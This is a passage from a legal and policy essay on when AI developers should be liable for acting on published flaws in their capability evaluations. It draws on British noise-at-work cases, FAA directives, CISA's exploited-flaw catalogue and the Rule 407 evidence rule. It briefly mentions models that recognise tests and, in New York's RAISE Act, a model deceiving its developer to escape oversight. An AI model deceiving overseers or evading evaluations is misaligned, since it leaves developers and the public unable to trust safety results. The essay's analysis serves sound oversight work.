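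The European Commission proposed protection at 85 dB(A) in 1982 and withdrew the proposal in 1984. A milder directive followed in 1986. The British authorities consulted on it from 1987, and their regulations came into force on 1 January 1990. The trial judge held that an average employer could rely on the Code until the consultation made the directive's terms generally known. He treated Pretty Polly and Meridian, a subsidiary of the textile group Courtaulds, as better informed and gave them an earlier date. The Court of Appeal set earlier dates, but the Supreme Court restored the trial judge's dates by three votes to two.

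| | Average employers: should have known | Average employers: liable from | Better-informed firms: should have known | Better-informed firms: liable from | Time allowed to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial judge and Supreme Court majority | 1987 consultation | January 1990 | Start of 1983 | Start of 1985 | About two years |
| Court of Appeal | 1987 | January 1988 | Early 1983 | Late 1983 | Six to nine months |
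| Lord Kerr, dissenting | 1976–77 | Late 1970s | Same | Same | No fixed period |

The courts disagreed about how much time to allow. The Court of Appeal thought six to nine months was enough, because by 1987 employers should already have known which of their workshops were too loud. In the Supreme Court, Lord Mance replied that the Code required surveys only where noise might exceed 90 dB(A), so employers with quieter workshops had no duty to measure them. He admitted that there was little evidence on the point, but two years matched the period courts had allowed in other cases.

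A developer doesn't need two years to rerun a cyber evaluation, but the comparison with employers is still useful because their grace period depended on the preparation they should already have done. A developer that records which release decisions relied on which tests can tell within a day whether a new paper affects it. Without those records it will need longer, and a court needn't allow the extra time.

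Lord Kerr thought the employers should have acted more than a decade earlier. They could have learned from the Code that some workers would lose hearing below 90 dB(A), and from 1976 they could have worked out roughly how many. The trial judge had also found that no reasonable employer could have used cost as an excuse for not offering ear protectors. The Code was described in its own text as a blueprint for action, and Lord Kerr wrote that it was "certainly not a blueprint for inaction". He was especially hard on an engineer who had testified that he always advised clients to work to 90. The engineer agreed that he had been telling them how to comply with the Code, which was different from telling them how to avoid foreseeable harm. Lord Clarke had at first found the employers' case attractive, but Lord Kerr persuaded him. Lord Saville, in the majority, thought the dissenters were relying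 on hindsight. *Factory fit*, in the Solicitors Journal, reported that employers and insurers welcomed the result as common sense, but judged the decision unsatisfactory in some crucial areas.

Lord Clarke pointed out that the science had scarcely changed since 1970, but industry and regulators had changed their view of what risk was acceptable. The average employer therefore became liable only twenty years after the research, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants AI developers' duties to form in the same way.

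Part of the delay had a respectable reason. In 1975 an official committee had recommended keeping the limit at 90 so that employers could concentrate "limited resources" on the workers at greatest risk, and in the early 1980s many people still worked in noise above that level. Skilled evaluators are scarce too, and work on a minor flaw takes time away from serious ones. But the main reason was that the government had published a figure and its inspectors had enforced it. A developer that relies on its own cyber test has no official figure to cite in its defence. Its position is closer to that of the shipyards in *Thompson*, and a court should expect it to act much sooner.

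*Baker* also provides the legal basis for a duty that arises in stages. In that case, the UK Supreme Court quoted Hale LJ's earlier remark that holding that an employer should have been aware of a risk is different from holding that it should have taken certain steps. An AI developer might be expected to know about a flaw within weeks of publication, but to act on it only after the finding has been replicated.

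### What American courts do with standards

When an industry accepts a safety practice, a committee often writes it down as a technical standard. American cases about standards are therefore a fair guide to how much weight courts give to acceptance. Hurwitz and Lu, who found that standards rarely decide a case, searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" and "technical standard" near the word "liability", and for the names of bodies that issue standards. They reviewed the results by hand and found 107 decisions that discussed standards in substance.

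Most exceptions to their main finding involve a legislature. Michigan, for instance, passed a law under which the maker of a federally approved drug is generally not liable for a defect in it. Without such a statute, courts give standards much less weight, and in one maritime case the court called them "mere evidence" of negligence.

Two of the decisions address whether a later standard can be evidence about an earlier time. In Fillingane v. Siemens (2002), Mississippi's highest court held that a standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what was widely known in 1974. In Sappington v. Skyjack (2008), a federal appeals court let an expert rely on a standard issued after the machine in question was made, but only to show that a safer design was feasible. By the same reasoning, a 2028 consensus document on cyber evaluations could help prove that a better test was possible in 2026,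 but it would not prove that developers knew at the time that their old test was broken.

Hurwitz and Lu also find that courts more readily trust a standard that looks like tested engineering practice than one that looks like ad hoc advocacy. A judge is likely to see a single critical paper as closer to advocacy, especially if a competitor wrote it. Independent confirmation would make that less likely.

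The survey supports little more than this. It states that its sample is not comprehensive, is too small for statistical analysis and mixes states with different rules. It offers a list of recurring questions, so "almost never" is an impression and not a measured rate. It covers only reported decisions, which leaves out settlements, and only cases that discussed standards at some length. Disputes that ended quickly because the defendant had plainly complied may well be missing.

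The authors also had ChatGPT look for patterns in their notes and write a first draft of the survey, which they then revised. They asked it to look for false citations, but at least one error remained. A footnote cites "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", which combines the names of two separate cases that the article cites elsewhere. The general finding agrees with what tort lawyers have long taught and is probably right, but anyone relying on a particular case should look it up first.

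### Developers who wait for each other

If the duty depends on acceptance, the companies it would bind have some control over when it takes effect. Without conspiring, each can decline to fix its test until a competitor does. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so two or three that wait can make a finding look contested.

Something like this may have happened with factory noise. British industry greeted the Commission's 1982 proposal with dismay. Courtaulds opposed it because of the cost, but did not argue that noise of 85 dB(A) was harmless. After the Commission withdrew the proposal, the courts took 1987 as the date by which average employers should have known of the danger. Smith LJ, who gave the main judgment in the Court of Appeal, said that, deciding alone, she would have held that the 1982 draft put every employer on notice. If the opposition helped to defeat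 the draft, it delayed the average employer's duty by about five years. Courtaulds benefited less, because the trial judge treated its part in the debate as proof that it knew about the danger by 1983.

Lord Dyson, who was in the majority in *Baker*, said that following an official code is no defence if heavy lobbying has lowered its requirements, if apathy has prevailed across the industry, or if the code has fallen behind the science. He found none of these in that case. His first exception leaves a gap, since it covers lobbying that weakens a standard but may not cover lobbying that keeps one from being raised. A court could close the gap by holding that a duty can form even if developers choose not to fix a test, because they can't stop a university from showing that the test's grader rejects correct answers.

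Parchomovsky and Stein make a related complaint, that deference to custom penalizes the company that innovates first. Suppose a developer replaces the discredited 40-task test with a new one, the new test misses a dangerous ability, and somebody gets hurt. The victim's lawyer will point out that every other developer was still running the old test. A developer that foresees this may prefer to keep running the old test too.

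The legal risk of abandoning a flawed test early is probably smaller than it sounds, at least in the United States. If courts rarely treat a departure from a written standard as enough to prove negligence, they are unlikely to find a developer negligent for a reasoned departure from a test with known faults. The risk shrinks further if the duty depends on whether evaluators accept the *finding*, rather than on whether they have all adopted one particular replacement test. A developer that moved early can then defend itself by citing the replications.

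English law can also make a company with more than average knowledge liable sooner than others. The trial judge in *Baker* admitted that it was unattractive for firms with safety departments to do worse than those that "wallow in relative ignorance". Lord Mance would have held the two better-informed firms liable only from the same date as other firms. He reasoned that they had discovered nothing new and had only taken a stricter view of facts available to everyone. Lord Dyson thought it was enough for earlier liability that they had themselves concluded the old limit was no longer acceptable, and his view prevailed.

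For AI developers, the disagreement is narrower than it looks. A developer that reruns its test privately and finds its own score wrong has new knowledge, and even Lord Mance would have held it responsible for acting on that knowledge. The two judges would disagree only about a developer whose staff read the same papers as everybody else but worried more. Lord Mance's view seems better in that case, because a company shouldn't lose a lawsuit merely because it considered the problem more carefully.

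### Signs of acceptance

A court will usually have to decide years later when a finding gained acceptance, so jurors need signs of acceptance that leave a dated record. Fathom, a group that wants experts to continually update the standard of care for AI, sympathises with the juror who must decide whether a company chose its evaluations reasonably ten years earlier in "a very messy and very nascent field".

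Independent replication is the best of them. Employers in the 1970s could find the risks of noise below 90 dB(A) in tables published in 1973 and again in the British Standard of 1976, but both rested on the same research from 1970. Likewise, five papers that cite one experiment provide no more evidence than the experiment itself. Some flaws are much easier to confirm than others. Anyone who has the imagined cyber test can check whether its grader rejects correct flags. Outsiders usually can't check whether the walkthroughs were in a model's training data, so a court may have to accept weaker confirmation of contamination or ask the developer what it found when it looked.

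Adoption of a finding counts most when a developer changes its practice to its own disadvantage and explains why, as OpenAI did when it stopped recommending a coding benchmark. Failure to adopt should count for little. It may mean that other developers examined the finding and rejected it, in which case they can give their reasons, or that nobody wanted the burden of changing.

Expert agreement is useful only if the experts were asked the right question. The engineers in *Baker* agreed because they were all describing how to comply with the Code. An expert on evaluations should say whether the test still supports the decision the developer based on it, not just whether other companies still run it. A court should also ask who employs the experts, since many of the people who know capability evaluations best work for developers. Hurwitz and Lu describe a case in which a committee's standard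 lost some authority because of doubts that its members represented a broad cross-section.

The last sign is an available fix. Mustill J held the shipyards liable from 1963, when employers could easily have found several workable kinds of ear protector, but not from 1951, when the only one on the market was obscure. A grader that accepts the flag only in lower case takes minutes to repair, so the duty to rerun the test can form as soon as somebody has confirmed the fault. If a model can recognise the test, there may be no better test to run. The developer's duty then is to rely less on the old score and take interim steps, such as lowering the alert threshold, until somebody builds a replacement.

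## The case for a duty only when an authority acts

A government could also let developers decide how to respond to a new paper until a public body with legal powers examines the finding and orders a response. The duty would begin with the order, which would state who must act, what they must do and by when. Aviation and computer security have worked roughly like this for years, so their experience offers some basis for judging the idea.

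### What an official check adds

In the invented example, an unexamined paper left a developer with 2.9% doubt about its old cyber result, and one successful replication raised the doubt to about 10%. Now suppose that a public laboratory checks the paper, and that it confirms 95% of sound findings and only 2% of unsound ones. After a confirmation, the chance that the paper is sound is

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 84%.

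The average doubt rises to about 17%, and the $400,000 retest is then worth nearly $1.4 million. If a laboratory had the power to demand records, including the training data that would reveal contamination, it could plausibly be that much better than a second academic team.

It also takes less work for one authority to check a paper than for every developer to do so. If carefully checking a paper takes an evaluator three weeks, ten developers would spend thirty weeks on it between them and might still disagree. When the authority sets a common deadline, developers have no reason to wait for each other, and years later a court can take the date from the order instead of working out when the finding gained acceptance.

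AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest commentary, adds that judges without deep technical expertise could make pivotal decisions that shape AI in unintended ways. It expresses similar doubt about state governments' expertise and calls on Congress to prevent fifty different sets of rules. But an agency needs funding to acquire expertise, so this argument supports only a well-funded authority.

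The size of the possible harm is a better reason. Ramakrishnan points out that liability can't give a developer enough incentive to prevent a harm so large that paying for it would bankrupt the developer. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment may even take more risks, because only a big commercial success could save it. An order that takes effect before anybody is hurt avoids both problems. But Ramakrishnan wants this kind of regulation alongside negligence, which most of his article defends. His argument supports giving an authority the power to act, but not telling courts to disregard a flaw until the authority has acted.

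### Aircraft of the same design

When one aircraft turns out to have a dangerous fault, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, can order the operators of similar aircraft to deal with it by issuing an airworthiness directive. *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires the FAA to find first that an unsafe condition exists in a product, and then that the condition is "likely to exist or develop" in others of the same type design. According to the US Government Publishing Office (GPO), the FAA issues the directive as a regulation under public rulemaking procedures, which normally means publishing a proposal and taking comments.

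Each directive specifies the inspections and repairs that operators must carry out and the operating limits they must follow. An operator that hasn't complied commits a separate violation every time it flies the aircraft. Anyone may propose a different fix or compliance time that would be acceptably safe, but may use it only after the responsible FAA manager approves it. Operators can usually still fly an aircraft to a repair facility, under their existing authority or a special permit.

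Under this system, the authority doesn't wait for a second accident, which makes the approach attractive for tests meant to prevent catastrophes. Because the system allows alternatives, it would also avoid requiring every developer to retest regardless of its other evidence. The developer that ran the faulty cyber test as one of ten, with the other nine in agreement, could ask the authority to accept those nine results in place of a new run. As with the repair flight, a developer might keep serving its model during the retest, with cyber use restricted.

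The analogy is weaker on what counts as the same design. Aircraft of one type are close copies of each other, while developers that run the same 40 tasks may give their models different tools and numbers of attempts. An order about a grader that accepts only lower-case flags should apply to every developer that used the original checking program, but not to those that wrote their own. A test flaw is also a less direct danger than an aircraft defect. A cracked wing is unsafe in itself, but a broken grader, like an inspection method that misses cracks, only means that nobody knows whether the model is safe. Lawmakers who copied the FAA's trigger word for word would therefore miss most evaluation flaws, because a paper about a grader doesn't establish an unsafe condition in any model. To cover those flaws, they would have to let serious doubt about a safety result trigger an order.

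### The catalogue of exploited software flaws

Software has far too many known flaws to fix all at once. Bitsight's *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) reports tens of thousands of new ones a year, and cites a study that found attackers using less than 4% of known flaws. In 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, began a catalogue of the flaws that attackers do use. According to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Information Systems at Increased Risk* (2025), CISA lists a flaw only if it has a number in the standard public register, there is reliable evidence of attackers exploiting it, and there is a clear remedy.

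A listing binds federal civilian agencies, because a statute requires them to obey CISA's directives. Agencies used to have about two weeks to fix most listed flaws. In June 2026 CISA replaced that default with a scheme based on four questions, which CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets out:

- whether the affected system is open to the public internet;
- whether the flaw is in the catalogue;
- whether an attacker could automate every step of an attack;
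- whether a successful attacker would gain partial or total control.

The answers set deadlines of 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, and some low-risk flaws can wait for the system's next major upgrade. For example, CISA added a flaw in a Microsoft cloud product on 4 December 2026 and gave agencies until 7 December.

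CISA answers the last three questions for every numbered flaw and leaves each agency to work out whether its systems are exposed. AI evaluations could use the same division of labour. An authority can establish that a grader is broken and whether the scores are too high or too low, but only the developer knows how much its release decision relied on the score. The deadline should depend on both the authority's findings and the developer's reliance on the score.

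The catalogue is still fairly small, with 1,814 entries on 6 December 2026 according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. But it is growing faster. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions in 2026 up to 27 November, against 224 in the same period of 2025. Growth matters because the list works by helping busy people decide what to do first, and those people are already behind. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to apply a patch, across organisations generally, rose by 11 days in a year.

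Evidence on compliance is mixed. The Record's *CISA* reports that Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, told Congress in 2023 that agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws in two years, and that the share exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72%. They fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. But the Interior Department Office of Inspector General found 9,384 instances past their deadline in that department alone. One flaw can affect many machines, so this count can exceed the number of flaws in the catalogue. Neither set of figures gives a compliance rate, because neither includes the total that agencies were supposed to fix. Goldstein was also speaking for the agency that runs the catalogue, and he defended its budget at the same hearing.

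The inspectors blamed weak guidance and oversight, and noted that the department's technology office had no inventory of systems reachable from the internet. An AI developer that doesn't record which tests it relied on has a similar gap.

The original directive required federal agencies to report their progress but set no penalty for missing deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Private companies may ignore the catalogue unless a contract requires them to follow it. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use, set 7 December 2026 as the date by which matching rules would become mandatory. A government that buys AI services could apply a list of evaluation flaws to its suppliers in the same way, without a new statute.

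CISA's evidence requirement would be a bad one to copy, because the agency lists a flaw only after attackers have begun to use it. In a Verizon study that the inspectors cite, the median time from publication to the first malicious scan was five days for flaws that end up in the catalogue, so a two-week deadline usually expired long after scanning began. With AI evaluations, waiting for evidence of exploitation would mean waiting until somebody had misused a model that had passed a bad test. The authority should need proof that the test is wrong, as the FAA needs proof of a dangerous fault, but not proof that anyone has been harmed as a result.

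In certain cases, the 2026 directive requires an agency to check whether an intruder got in before it applied the patch (CISA, 2026). If a retest shows that a model is more dangerous than its developer believed, the developer should likewise search its records for misuse during the months when the safeguards were missing.

### A European rule without a list

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which include most software and connected devices. The *Annexes to the Cyber Resilience Act* require manufacturers, where applicable and on the basis of a risk assessment, to put products on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". *Known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch*, a guide by the compliance company Sorena, points out that this doesn't mean without any vulnerabilities. It also distinguishes this rule, which applies at launch, from the Act's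 rules for flaws that emerge later.

No official keeps a list for this purpose. The manufacturer decides first whether a flaw is known and exploitable, and a market surveillance authority may disagree afterwards. The European Commission published guidance on 27 July 2026, which Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes as non-binding but likely to guide those authorities. Most of the Act's duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), so nobody yet knows how well companies will comply. Since 11 September 2026, however, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* (2026).

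The Act only partly fits the argument for leaving the decision to an authority. Legislators passed a general rule, and a newly discovered flaw can now block a launch without any further order. This is much closer to a duty that begins when a flaw is published, except that elected lawmakers created it. The Act also leaves open what "known" means, a question that arises in another form under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

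An equivalent rule for AI might forbid developers from using a test to justify releasing a model if the test has a known fault that could change the result. The rule would apply only before release, so an authority would still need the power to issue individual orders about models already in use.

### What the AI statutes require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the leading American example. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer of frontier models to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses its capability thresholds and how it updates the framework, including "any criteria that trigger updates". The developer must review the framework "at least once per year" and publish any material change, with reasons,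 within 30 days.

This doesn't oblige a developer to respond when somebody else publishes a flaw. Each company chooses its own criteria for an update and needn't include outside research among them. But if a company does include it, the duty to "comply with" its framework makes that commitment legally binding. For example, a company that promises in its framework to rerun any evaluation within 30 days of a confirmed error must do so. Unfortunately, this means that developers who promise less have fewer legal duties.

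SB 53 comes closer to requiring a developer to correct a published result. It prohibits any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", except one that was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could hardly rely on that exception if it had read the paper about the broken grader and then cited the old 45% score, without comment, in the report on its next model. It would have a better defence for leaving the old report on its website, because it published that report before anyone knew of the fault.

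In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature also declares that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The declaration is part of a statement of purpose and creates no separate duty, so it is still up to the courts to decide what due care requires.

Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closer to California's law, and the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same annual review as California's law and the same phrase about criteria that trigger updates. It also requires developers to report a "critical safety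 incident" within 72 hours. The definition covers several kinds of actual harm, as well as a model that deceives its developer to escape oversight in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Discovering that a test gave the wrong answer isn't an incident, even if the developer relied on that answer to release a model.

A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services could matter more. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that the office has rulemaking authority. It might use that authority to require developers to respond to confirmed evaluation flaws, although a developer could argue that such a rule went beyond the Act. From January 2028 the office must also publish an annual report, which can include any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety. It could name discredited tests there without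 making a rule, but this would not legally bind developers.

The maximum penalty under the RAISE Act is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. If the office did require retests, and treated each missed one as a single violation, a developer could expect to save money by skipping a $400,000 retest unless the chance of the maximum fine was at least 40%. The FAA counts every flight as a separate violation, which is a much stronger deterrent. An AI regulator could do the same for each day that a developer serves the model without the retest.

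In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. A developer would struggle to call a test with a proven fault state of the art, so the Act more naturally covers a flaw published by somebody else than the American statutes do. Companies can also sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories undertake to update their report on a model when they have good reason to think its conclusions about risk no longer hold, and a sound paper about a decisive test could be such a reason. Neither the requirement nor the undertaking sets a deadline that runs from the paper's publication, and the developer is the first to judge whether the paper matters.

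Congress could override the state laws but hadn't done so by early December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws but would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November elections, though she thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

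The Senate approach comes closest in American politics to a duty that an authority enforces. But a broadly worded override of state law could displace negligence claims as well as statutes. If Congress did that without giving any agency the power and staff to act on faulty tests, a developer could ignore a published flaw without legal consequence.

### Slow agencies and unlisted flaws

Authorities are often slow. In the British noise cases, eight years passed between the European Commission's first proposal and the regulations that bound employers. A developer may have retired a model well before its next annual framework review, let alone before a public rulemaking ends. CISA shows that an agency can act within days, but other people have usually numbered the flaw and written the patch before it acts. An AI authority would have to investigate more cases from scratch. It could save time by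 issuing provisional notices that require only cheap precautions and lapse after, say, 60 days unless it confirms the flaw.

An authority can also lose its funding. Goldstein told Congress that a significant budget cut would be "catastrophic" and would leave CISA unable to keep track of agencies' weaknesses. If developers owed nothing until an authority acted, they would owe nothing when budget cuts kept it from acting.

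Industry influence is harder to deal with. The authority would need experts in capability evaluations, and Ramakrishnan describes how closely such experts are tied to the companies. Former employees of the big developers founded many of the leading independent testing organisations, and they may still own shares in those developers. METR, for example, has employed several people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Testing organisations also depend on developers' goodwill for access to models. None of this shows that anyone has biased a finding. But an expert who wanted to favour a developer could most easily do it by leaving a flaw off the list, because outsiders rarely notice an omission. The authority should therefore publish its reasons when it declines to list a reported flaw.

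Companies may also come to treat any unlisted flaw as permitted. The engineer in *Baker* who always advised clients to work to 90 decibels treated an official limit in much the same way. CISA's catalogue isn't complete. GCVE's *KEV catalogs* compares several such lists, including a private one with 2,803 entries, about a thousand more than CISA's. The two lists may use different standards of evidence, so CISA hasn't necessarily missed a thousand flaws, but a company that patches only what CISA lists is probably leaving some exploited flaws open.

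An authority can reduce this danger by stating that a flaw isn't permitted just because it is unlisted, much as the FTC extended its Log4j warning to similar vulnerabilities. A developer that ignored an obvious and well-replicated flaw missing from the list could still be liable for negligence. Hurwitz and Lu's survey suggests that few courts would accept compliance with an official list as a complete defense.

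That is also the main legal weakness in the claim that a duty should arise *only* when an authority acts. Courts won't adopt that limit on their own, so a legislature would have to give developers immunity. AI Frontiers describes a Californian proposal of this kind, SB 813, which would have shielded developers from liability claims if they complied with third-party standards. Immunity is defensible for a flaw that an authority has examined and found unimportant, since the developer has then relied on a competent public decision. For a flaw that nobody has examined, immunity would protect a developer merely because the authority had not had time to review it.

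### An entry in a list of evaluation flaws

No government appears to keep a list of flaws in AI capability tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute have both found faults in such tests, so they have the skills to start one. They would need reports from outside researchers, who may want legal protection first, and a legislature to make the entries binding.

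An entry for the imagined cyber test might look like this. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | 2027-014, listed 3 March 2027 |
| Test affected | The 40-task cyber exercise, versions 1.0 to 1.3, and any variant that uses the same checking program |
| Fault | The program rejects correct flags that contain capital letters, and the instructions don't mention this |
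| Effect on scores | Too low, by 3 to 9 tasks out of 40 in the models checked |
| Evidence | The original paper, and two teams that separately regraded stored answers |
| Who must act | Any developer that used the score to place a model below a capability threshold |
| Within 3 days | Lower the alert threshold from 24 tasks to 16, or restrict cyber use |
| Within 14 days | Regrade stored answers with the corrected program and report the result |
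| Within 60 days | Rerun the test if the stored answers are missing or the new score crosses the original threshold |
| Alternatives | Other tests that support the same decision, if the authority agrees |
| Review | After six months, or sooner if new evidence appears |

The field for the effect on scores is the most useful for telling urgent entries from minor ones, because the short deadlines are mainly for faults that hide ability. The authority should give a range and name the models it checked, since a fault that made one model fail nine tasks may not have affected another model's score.

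This example suits a list because the grader is easy to repair. CISA's requirement of a clear remedy would keep many of the worst flaws off the list, such as a test that models can recognise. But CISA doesn't always wait for a perfect repair. In January 2024 it ordered agencies to disconnect vulnerable remote-access software within three days. Listing a test that has no good substitute could likewise make interim precautions compulsory.

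The public entry should leave out the tasks and their answers, which would contaminate the next generation of models, and any precise description of a shortcut, which could end up in training data and teach models to use it. The authority could give developers those details privately and publish only which test is affected, how serious the fault is and when each deadline falls.

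## The case for protecting those who find flaws

A list of evaluation flaws is useful only while people keep looking for flaws and reporting them. But a developer that investigates its own tests creates records that an injured person's lawyer can use against it, so the threat of lawsuits may lead it to investigate and publish less.

Anyone who takes this worry seriously would want the law to ensure a supply of findings first, and then attach duties only in ways that don't punish the finder. In the invented figures for the cyber test, a sound paper made a $400,000 retest worth $1.6 million to a developer that relied heavily on the test. If five such developers retest, the paper produces a net gain of $6 million. It may therefore be sensible to give up some courtroom evidence in return for more findings, as long as the law gives up only the evidence that discourages people from looking for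 flaws.

### Repairs after an injury

American courts already exclude some evidence for this reason. If a customer falls on a shop's broken step and the owner repairs it the next day, the customer's lawyer cannot use the repair to prove negligence in federal court. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence excludes evidence of any measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely when it is offered for that purpose. Courts have applied the same principle to safety devices, changes in company rules and the dismissal of employees.

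The drafters' first ground was that a repair isn't an admission of fault, because people also repair things after pure accidents. They quoted an English judge, Baron Bramwell, who in 1869 rejected the idea that the world must have been foolish before merely because it "gets wiser as it gets older". They found the second ground more impressive: the law shouldn't discourage people from making things safer.

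Suppose the imagined developer learns that a criminal used its model to lock the hospital's records. It repairs the grader, discovers that the model actually solved 27 tasks, and adds a classifier. The hospital can't use the added classifier to prove that the developer had been careless, but can use it for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness, or showing that a classifier was feasible if the developer denies it. If the developer concedes feasibility, it can usually keep the classifier out of evidence on that point.

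The rule covers only measures taken after the injury, and it protects only the party that took them. The Third Circuit applied both limits in *Diehl v. Blaw-Knox* (2004). In May 1999 a road-building machine reversed into Timothy Diehl, a labourer, and crushed his lower leg. His employer, which owned the machine, then welded a bumper around the rear wheels, moved the alarm to the back and put up warning signs. Diehl sued the manufacturer and lost after the trial judge kept evidence of these changes from the jury. The appeals court ordered a new trial, reasoning that the employer wasn't a defendant and so wouldn't be harmed by the evidence. It added that the manufacturer's 1983 redesign fell outside the rule because it came 16 years before the accident.

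*Diehl* fits the case for protecting finders fairly well. If one developer publishes a corrected grader and a second keeps the broken one, a hospital attacked through the second developer's model can show the jury the correction without putting the first developer at risk. Timing still matters. In an earlier case that the Third Circuit discusses, a court excluded another company's later design because it did little to show what was reasonable when the defendant made its product. A correction published in June is likewise weak evidence about a release in March, but good evidence about a model still running in September.

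Rule 407 covers only repairs made after someone is hurt, so a developer that repairs its test before then gets no help from it, even though it did what the public would want. Often it won't need help, since a prompt repair is good evidence of care. But it is exposed if it repaired the test and was slow to act on models it had already released.

### Investigations

A more serious gap for capability evaluations is that Rule 407 may protect the repair but not the investigation that led to it. On 22 April 1974 Pan Am Flight 812 crashed into a mountainside in Bali, killing everyone on board. At trial the families' lawyers used two reports on the airline's safety. Pan Am's staff wrote one, which was dated the day after the crash but had plainly taken months to prepare. The Federal Aviation Administration wrote the other after the crash. The Ninth Circuit held in *In Re Aircrash in Bali, Indonesia*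 (1989) that the jury could see both. Pan Am's report wasn't a response to the crash, and using the official report didn't penalise a voluntary effort because the law required Pan Am to cooperate with it. The jury found management liable for wilful misconduct in entrusting the flight to its captain, which removed a treaty limit on damages of $75,000 per passenger.

The judges left open whether Rule 407 covers a company's voluntary study after an accident. They noted that two courts had applied the rule only to actual remedial measures, not to the first steps towards finding out whether any were needed, while another court had protected an accounting report. The narrower view could discourage developers from retesting, because the hospital can't use the developer's new classifier as evidence but can use the retest that showed the need for it.

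Courts also disagree about whether the defendant's reason for acting matters. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) contrasts two cases about medical products. In *Chlopek*, a manufacturer changed the warning label on a cooling device after a patient lost most of a toe. A federal appeals court excluded the new label from evidence, calling the company's motive irrelevant. In *Davol*, the trial judge in a hernia mesh case required some connection between the injury and the later measure. He worried that the rule would otherwise have no logical limit and might cover a change made ten years later.

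McQuillan prefers the *Davol* approach, but it fits evaluations badly. A developer will often fix a grader because it read a paper, without knowing that a criminal has already used its model against a hospital. *Chlopek* would protect that fix, while *Davol* might not, even though fear that the fix will be used as evidence could discourage the developer whether or not it knew of the attack.

State law adds to the uncertainty, since most injury claims go to state courts. McQuillan cites a count of at least 42 states with evidence codes patterned on the federal one, but the codes vary. Under *Rule 407* of the Texas Rules of Evidence, a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect in its product is admissible to prove the defect. A letter telling customers that a test was broken may not count as such a notice, because the fault is in the test and a court may not treat the model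 as a product. A cautious lawyer might still advise against sending it.

Rule 407 may not produce many extra repairs. The Third Circuit quotes another appeals court, which called judges, lawyers and law professors "dubious experts" on why manufacturers change their products, because they reason without evidence of industry practice. The same doubt applies to the rule's main premise, that companies would make fewer repairs if juries could hear about them.

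### Confidential reports in hospitals

American hospitals have a stronger protection that covers the finding itself. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can voluntarily report injuries, near misses and unsafe conditions to a patient safety organisation, usually a private body, which analyses them and suggests improvements. The U.S. Code's *Privilege and confidentiality protections* shield this material from subpoenas in civil, criminal and administrative cases, with some exceptions. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly breaks the confidentiality rule can face a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §299b–22*. Hospitals may not punish staff who report in good faith.

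The Act doesn't let a hospital hide what happened to a patient. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), explains that the Act protects data or analysis that a provider prepares for a patient safety organisation and sends to it. The protection doesn't cover medical records, billing information or other original records.

An equivalent for AI would let the hospital's lawyers obtain the model's 40 stored answers and its original score, but not the memo in which the developer's staff explained to a reporting body that the grader was broken. The hospital would lose little in this example, because its own expert could regrade the answers and reach the same conclusion. It would lose much more if the developer had found contamination by searching its own training data, because the expert might not know what to look for.

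The evidence that protected reporting makes patients safer is disappointing. HHS OIG found that 27% of hospitalised patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, were harmed by their care in 2008, the year the reporting organisations began work. In 2018 the figure was 25%. That is a small improvement, and nobody knows what the rate would have been without the Act, so the figures can't establish whether it worked. Studies have found that some reporting organisations helped their member hospitals, but there is little research on the effect of the reporting programme as a whole.

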